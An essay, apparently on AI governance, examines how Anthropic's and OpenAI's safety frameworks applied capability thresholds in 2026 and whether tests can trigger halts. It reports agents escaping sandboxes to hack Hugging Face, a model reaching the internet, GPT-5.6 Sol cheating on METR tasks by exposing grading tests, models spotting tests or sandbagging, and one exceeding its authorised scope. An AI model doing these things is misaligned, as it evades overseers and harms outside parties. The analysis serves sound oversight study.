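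The revision therefore made one part of the test harder to meet and another easier. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that it had not crossed CB-2. Under the wording in force two weeks earlier, the statement about uplift would have come close to an admission that it had, provided the weapons in question were destructive enough. Anthropic said it had revised the threshold to track the danger better, and replacing an expert is a clearer standard than significant help. Still, this was the second time it had rewritten a requirement within about two weeks of having to apply it.

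The finding had limited consequences. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing type of protection to more uses and to advise policymakers on how to detect the threat. It thinks such a model calls for much stronger security, but presents this only as a recommendation to the industry.

### Did the policy produce safeguards?

In the policy's first year, Anthropic said that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3 in time. In October 2024 it published a plan for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks. It had real-time filters running seven months later. This roughly matches Karnofsky's prediction that a threshold some way off would give managers a date to work towards.

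Anthropic might have built some of these safeguards without a policy. No AI company wants its product linked to a biological attack, and stolen model weights would also be a commercial disaster. But the filters sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers, and most of the benefit goes to the public. Without a rule, managers could easily have put them off until after the next release. The policy probably made them arrive earlier and work better, though most of the evidence for this comes from the company.

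The public goals introduced in version 3.0 have also had some success. One was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks of the weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's reward programme for outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and wrote the report assessing it, but it had described its confidence as only moderate, so the target was not obviously easy.

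### Did it bind Anthropic to stop?

The research threshold tested the policy harder in November 2026. Anthropic had already redefined the threshold twice that year. The February text referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress, not the productivity of its researchers, which could double without doubling the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives the example of computing power and better methods normally making training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would make it about eighty-one times as effective in the same period, because two years' gains multiply.

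Version 3.4, from July, also excluded a case that had come up in discussion. If a chip shortage halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it, the rate would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met, even though the tools were making an enormous difference. Anthropic reasoned that such progress might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus on 2 November, it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, which the October version had not mentioned. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic admitted it had failed to notice such an acceleration in the past until after it had occurred, and that it might rewrite the policy. On 5 November METR published an outside review based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems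 about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up.

On 9 November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day another amendment to the prospectus said that Anthropic had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the second rested on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

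Anthropic had thus made a finding against itself before the evidence from any single model required it. This gives some support to the argument that findings are more honest when the response they trigger is milder, as may have happened when EU ministers knew that Spain's fine could be zero. Securities law probably also helped, because a company can be sued for hiding a known risk from investors. Telling investors that its research was accelerating dramatically may also have helped the sale.

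The finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically check its models' behaviour, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

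A promise to delay would have applied if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead. It is hard to see how it could have had any. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. There is also no sign that Anthropic had strong evidence that all its close competitors had contained the risk.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November. It would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then. The company had also moved staff to safety work, fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and paused general releases of new frontier models. It would wait 14 days before using any new model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed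 limit’ on AI*, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He said the company had delayed the training "proactively", to hold itself to a higher standard, and not because of any incident.

The longest delay Anthropic has announced in connection with its safeguards came after it had dropped its pledge to pause, and Amodei did not present the delay as a policy requirement. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The original pledge had a weaker condition, requiring Anthropic to stop if the safeguards for a particular model were not ready. Anthropic never had to stop under that pledge, and its board removed the pledge nine months before the company announced that it had met its research threshold.

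## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023–2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, OpenAI still had a similar one on its website. Its Preparedness Framework required it to stop developing any model that reached the highest level of danger until it had settled on safeguards. In August, OpenAI's tests suggested that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI held back part of the work on Astra and began releasing the model four weeks later. It also paused training twice that year after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped their test environments, although none of the framework's thresholds covered escapes.

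### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade was Medium or below after safeguards were added, and could continue developing it only if that grade was High or below. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, summarized the rule for Critical models as "do not train further" and, ideally, go back to an earlier saved version.

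OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions, and moved persuasion to other policies. The framework now covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it makes such harm much more likely by known routes, and Critical if it opens up a new route.

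| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful security flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| During development | Security controls, plus protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale use inside OpenAI | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |
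| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

Under the 2025 text, a halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* a standard for Critical models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet written one. Read alone, the clause would let OpenAI end a halt by writing a document. Another passage mostly closes this loophole by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

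The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends a response. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the framework denies the group any power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and decisions stand unless the board reverses them. Changes to the framework go through the same procedure. Unless the board intervenes, Altman can therefore choose the advisers, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, choose the response and change the framework.

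### If a rival is less careful

The 2025 version added a clause that applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

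This clause can release OpenAI from a restraint, like the clause that let navies build 16-inch guns when Japan refused the lower limit. The 1936 limit rose automatically to a figure written in the treaty, whereas OpenAI would choose how far to relax its safeguards. The minimum it must keep also depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could stay ahead of it with very few, so the condition about overall risk would have to provide most of the protection. That condition may be easy to meet in the situation the clause describes, because once attackers can get dangerous help from one company, a second source adds less risk.

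The trigger event is also hard to establish, since companies keep their internal safeguards private. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI complained of making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI could hardly have rigorously confirmed that those laboratories' standards were weaker, and there is no sign that it invoked the clause that year.

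OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less visible way. Under the framework, the advisory group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgment, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's behaviour affected it.

### The first High model

OpenAI had written in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

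Critics soon accused OpenAI of leaving out the required protection against models that deceive or work against their developers. OpenAI replied that it needed this protection only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning they could work for long periods without direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the safeguards has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had listed this safeguard with the word "probably", so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity under pressure. But OpenAI was the company accused as well as the only body with authority to interpret the text, and it interpreted the ambiguity in its own favour.

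### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model, and a more capable unreleased model escaped the isolated test environment by using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services.

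The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Several critics argued that the models must already be Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have suitable safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework made the models Critical. But he conceded that the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and that the ones used against Hugging Face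 might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a report.

The critics had a stronger argument under the other half of the threshold, which covers new kinds of attack carried out from a general goal. The agents had planned and completed an attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI could still have replied that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, since the framework does not define the word, but it never argued this in public. The company assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and did not announce a level for the unreleased model.

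### Astra

OpenAI reached the first finding about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

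OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results as reasons. The monitoring OpenAI now required added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

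Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run, which was training future versions of Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI feared the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

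In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the July breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

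These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself. About one jailbreak request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI added separate filters and monitors. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks that had nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

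### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

OpenAI met some of the framework's requirements early and others only on a generous reading.

| The 2025 text | What OpenAI did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding | Tightened controls within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical | Yes |
| Halt development of a Critical model until there is a standard for safeguards | Paused work that missed the new controls, but continued smaller-scale training | Only if the new controls count as the standard |
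| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Declared them sufficient two days before the rollout and restricted the strongest cyber functions | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgment |
| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August and named Astra Critical two weeks later under the old text | No |

Whether OpenAI broke its promise to halt depends partly on when the duty began. Forlini wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached Critical. If that duty began on 6 August, OpenAI carried out only part of it. If it began with the formal finding on 1 September, there was no halt, because OpenAI used the same post to announce the finding and declare its safeguards sufficient. The largest run had resumed four days earlier.

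OpenAI could prepare its response for 26 days before making the finding that required it, whereas an American president who found that India had tested a bomb had to impose sanctions "forthwith". The delay did not necessarily make anyone less safe, since OpenAI used those days to strengthen its controls and had slowed down because it was unsure. But if a company may delay the finding until it has met the requirements that the finding triggers, it will never have to halt under this clause.

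OpenAI said it did not stop completely because it needed smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. That makes practical sense, because it is hard to test a monitor without a model to use it on. The framework has no exception for such work, though OpenAI could easily have included one. A clause that allowed safety tests and banned everything else would have let outsiders tell whether the company was keeping its promise.

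### Pauses that no threshold required

The framework's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do and don't cover what happens when one actually breaks out, so OpenAI had no fixed response to the July breach. It first stopped using advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each type of work before allowing it to resume. The two-week training pause followed.

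OpenAI had made a similar decision about a model built for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI suspended access to the model because, during limited internal use, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

After the breach, OpenAI wrote a much tighter rule for its staff. It now aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is also a trigger clause, and it defaults to a pause when staff are unsure. When it is unclear whether a model is Critical, the decision stays with the chief executive.

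In a new escape on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. AP had linked the pause to another disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

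Detection time had fallen from nine days to a quarter of an hour. OpenAI also replayed the record of the July breach with the new monitors running, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a real escape because the designers already knew what had happened, but the September result supports the replay's result. Containment had improved less. The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its stricter network controls and 23 days after it restarted its largest run on the ground that new security requirements were in place.

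In its third decision, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

| Event | When OpenAI knew | Response | End of the response |
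|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, nine days after the attack began | Limits on research runs, a two-week training pause, largest run on hold | Largest run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the discovery |
| Tests cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 6 August | Pause on Astra work that missed new controls, announced the next day | Gradual, as each type of work met the controls |
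| Research model reaches the internet, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in tests | Not public | October release shelved | Still held back on 18 November |

The framework comes closest to covering the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It requires sufficient safeguards against a misaligned model before release and lists reliable obedience to instructions as one possible safeguard, but it sets no minimum test score. So OpenAI could have released a model with the same test results and argued that its monitors would catch any failures.

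No rule required OpenAI to stop work, but it said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of its models' abilities. It also told reporters that the August measures were not a direct reaction to the breach alone. Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety, said work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because an agent that gets out of a test environment can damage the company's own systems, and another attack on an outside firm would have brought lawsuits and closer attention from governments. A company has less reason to stop work on a model that is dangerous mainly in the hands of paying customers, so these pauses do not show how OpenAI would behave in that case.

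OpenAI's pauses do weaken the argument that no leading company can afford to stop alone. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down because its own safeguards were good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had reported escapes by its own models too. OpenAI paused anyway and still released Astra in early September. It later said that stopping had hurt it competitively, without giving a figure. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and parts of the research continued during the first one. A six-month halt might hurt a company far more.

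### The unfinished rewrite

By early December OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework it had announced in August. It had given no publication date and had explained only that the old text no longer fitted its models. The first Critical model therefore went through the process before the company had finished rewriting the rules for it.

According to OpenAI's November post, a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. Teams write safety cases, documented arguments that a particular use is safe enough. OpenAI adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas the 2025 framework requires the group to review every release the framework covers. The blog post does not repeal the framework, but employees and outsiders now have two descriptions of the procedure and no official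 statement of how they fit together.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safeguards. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge in September. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of access like an employee's, while the new assessors get the access OpenAI thinks each project needs. The assessors can publish evidence that OpenAI has misjudged a model, but no one outside the company can make the finding that triggers a halt.

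On 29 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules for the whole industry. Companies would agree on a series of capability limits and prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each one. For the first limit, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI argued that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, a problem its rival-release clause also tries to address. The proposal did not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the proposal also left open who would verify a company's claim that it could spot risky behaviour.

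OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as the main basis for setting the limits. It published its own models' scores over time to help create a common yardstick. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores, and that perplexity does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because those scores come from the company's internal code.

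## Whether an AI test result can serve as a trigger event

OpenAI took 26 days to go from suspecting that Astra was a Critical model to saying so. The Security Council sometimes took longer to agree on sanctions after a North Korean nuclear test, but its members did not spend that time arguing about whether a test had happened. A nuclear explosion happens at a single moment, shakes the ground far outside the country responsible, and often comes with an announcement, whereas a model's abilities grow gradually inside a company's computers, and nobody can measure them without first designing a test.

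### How outsiders detect a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) records that 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection of North Korea's sixth test, on 3 September 2017. Member states got the data immediately and an automatic analysis about an hour later. Within two days, analysts using 131 seismic stations had located the event within an area of 109 square kilometres around the known test site and found it consistent with a man-made explosion. North Korea had already declared that it had tested a hydrogen bomb.

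Agencies' estimates of the North Korean test's size differed. The CTBTO first put the magnitude at 5.8 and later at 6.1, while the US Geological Survey began at 5.2 and soon moved to 6.3, according to 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017). The differences didn't matter because the Council had banned nuclear tests of any size. If it had banned only those above magnitude 6, the test would have been allowed under the CTBTO's first estimate but not its second. Most AI thresholds have this problem because they set a cutoff on something that increases gradually.

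Even for a nuclear test, physical proof can arrive late or not at all. The CTBTO can't classify an explosion as nuclear until a station detects radioactivity in the air. After North Korea's 2013 test, CTBTO stations in Japan and Russia took about 55 days to detect radioactive xenon, and by then the UN Security Council had already imposed new sanctions. No station detected any after the 2017 test, the largest of North Korea's six, so that test would not have triggered a clause that required physical proof. The CTBTO leaves the final judgment to its member states, which had little to decide because North Korea had announced the test itself.

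Small explosions are harder to tell apart from earthquakes. Three weeks after North Korea's 2017 nuclear test, China's earthquake agency called a magnitude 3.4 tremor near the site a "suspected explosion", while South Korea's agency judged it natural (Fortune, *Earthquake Detected Near North Korea's Nuclear Test Site*, 2017).

### One model and three time horizons

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It gives the model a large set of software tasks, fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against misreading a ten-hour horizon to mean that the model can run for ten hours without help.

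METR (2026) published its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

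METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. The table applies a hypothetical law that requires developers to stop work on any model with a horizon of 24 hours or more.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Is the best estimate above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
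| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Whether the developer must stop depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the model's result to the reading on a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots.

The gap is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its set would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Suppose a model solves one of those five honestly, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR excludes the three tasks it cheated on, the rate is 50%, based on two tasks.

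It isn't obvious which rule lawmakers should choose. A model that steals the answer has not shown whether it could do the work. But if lawmakers worry about models that get around restrictions, stealing the answer is itself evidence of the danger. METR's usual rule also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so a developer close to the threshold would have less reason to train its model not to cheat. And METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

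METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was probably sensible, but it required judgment, which a clause tied to METR's number would not have allowed.

A test result can be in doubt even without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. The hypothetical threshold falls inside that interval too, so the law would also have to specify whether such an uncertain result triggers the clause.

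That choice can matter as much as the threshold itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol under the usual rule, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate and the bottom is a little under half of it. If later measurements are equally uncertain, a law that applies as soon as METR can't rule out a 24-hour horizon will take effect at an estimate of about 7 hours, while one that waits until METR can rule out anything shorter than 24 hours will take effect at about 54. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that pace, the second law would take effect about a year after the first.

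METR has since added much longer tasks, which should ease the shortage of long tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes tasks that call for judgment, such as one in which models had to design new AI tests. METR's staff found none of those tests useful, Newsroom America reports. A model could therefore pass a 24-hour threshold on programming and still be a poor researcher.

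Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He relies on OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI, and says the gap between the chart and real research has been growing. If he is right, the hypothetical law would raise many false alarms. But his evidence comes from companies that the law would restrain, and he had little from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

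### Beginners in a biology laboratory

For weapons thresholds, testers have to find out what a model enables a person to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless version of Karnofsky's ideal test that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Both groups worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

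Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Of the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it, and the AI group usually got further through the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

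If a threshold applied once AI doubled a beginner's chance of success, this result would not show whether the models had crossed it, because the interval includes both AI more than doubling that chance and AI reducing it. Karnofsky's suggested threshold, a chance above 10%, has the same problem, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. The tasks were also easier than making a weapon, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the steps together.

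A bigger trial would narrow the range. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A trial that size would take money and, above all, time. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models.

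Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more out of the same models. Anthropic's written planning trial in 2025 found a much larger effect, with participants who used AI scoring about two and a half times as high as those who didn't. The two trials used different models and participants, but the contrast suggests that a threshold based on written answers would produce false alarms about beginners' hands-on ability.

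### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and the newest models often can. This differs from a nuclear explosion, whose size does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use, based on 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one random record of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest models and 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an everyday rate, because the researchers asked the models outright, and a model working on a task may never assess whether it is being tested.

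A test result can be misleading in either direction if the model detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they identified the situation as a test, which would lead testers to miss a danger. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But it might instead misbehave because it has detected that the scenario isn't real, which would cause a false alarm.

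Reading what a model writes isn't enough to tell whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. In all six, they could partly distinguish test questions from ordinary ones from the models' internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed the test. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over.

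Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside tester that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included remarks about being in a test. Under a trigger clause, such a refusal would leave nobody to make the finding, so the clause's default would apply.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A clause that applies only when testers observe bad behaviour would not be triggered by a model that had learned to hide it.

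### Acting when nobody can rule it out

Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI, with Astra, both treated an unclear test result as enough reason to act. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that the company had "not yet determined" to be far enough below a threshold, though Anthropic could remove them if further tests cleared the model.

This standard reverses the default, as the Pressler Amendment did for Pakistan's aid. It reduces missed events, and a test can still clearly show that no trigger event occurred. Hong and colleagues' figures, for example, rule out that AI tripled an average beginner's chance of success, but not that it doubled it.

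False alarms will become more common as models improve. METR built research tasks meant to take an expert eight hours and found that models did about as well as people did in their first two hours. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) took this as a sign that it would get harder to prove that a model can't do something dangerous. Once models pass every test that is practical to run, a developer won't be able to rule out any dangerous capability, and every new model will trigger the clause.

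A company can accept that if the response is a filter that blocks some harmless biology questions. If the response is a halt, the company has a strong reason to declare the danger ruled out, and it can do so by running an easy test. Painter, who directs policy at METR, complained that developers' reports tended to explore what a model could do without making the tasks harder until it failed. A clause could require a developer to show such failures before it claims that a model is below the threshold. Karnofsky notes that a model might pass even the hardest practical test and still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, so a model without that ability will sometimes trigger a cautious rule, however good the tests are.

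### Fixed rules and outside testers

A law could fix the scoring rule in advance, which would stop anyone from choosing the rule after seeing the result. But if the law had adopted METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have been 11.3 hours and the developer could have continued. The law would then have turned a number that METR distrusted into an official finding.

Tests rarely go as planned, so the rule for judging them may need to change. Hong and colleagues had registered their trial in advance, but after it ended they cut the quantity of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, citing practical limits of the experiment. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either side. A company that revises a test usually knows its model's score, so it could choose a change that favours the result it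 wants.

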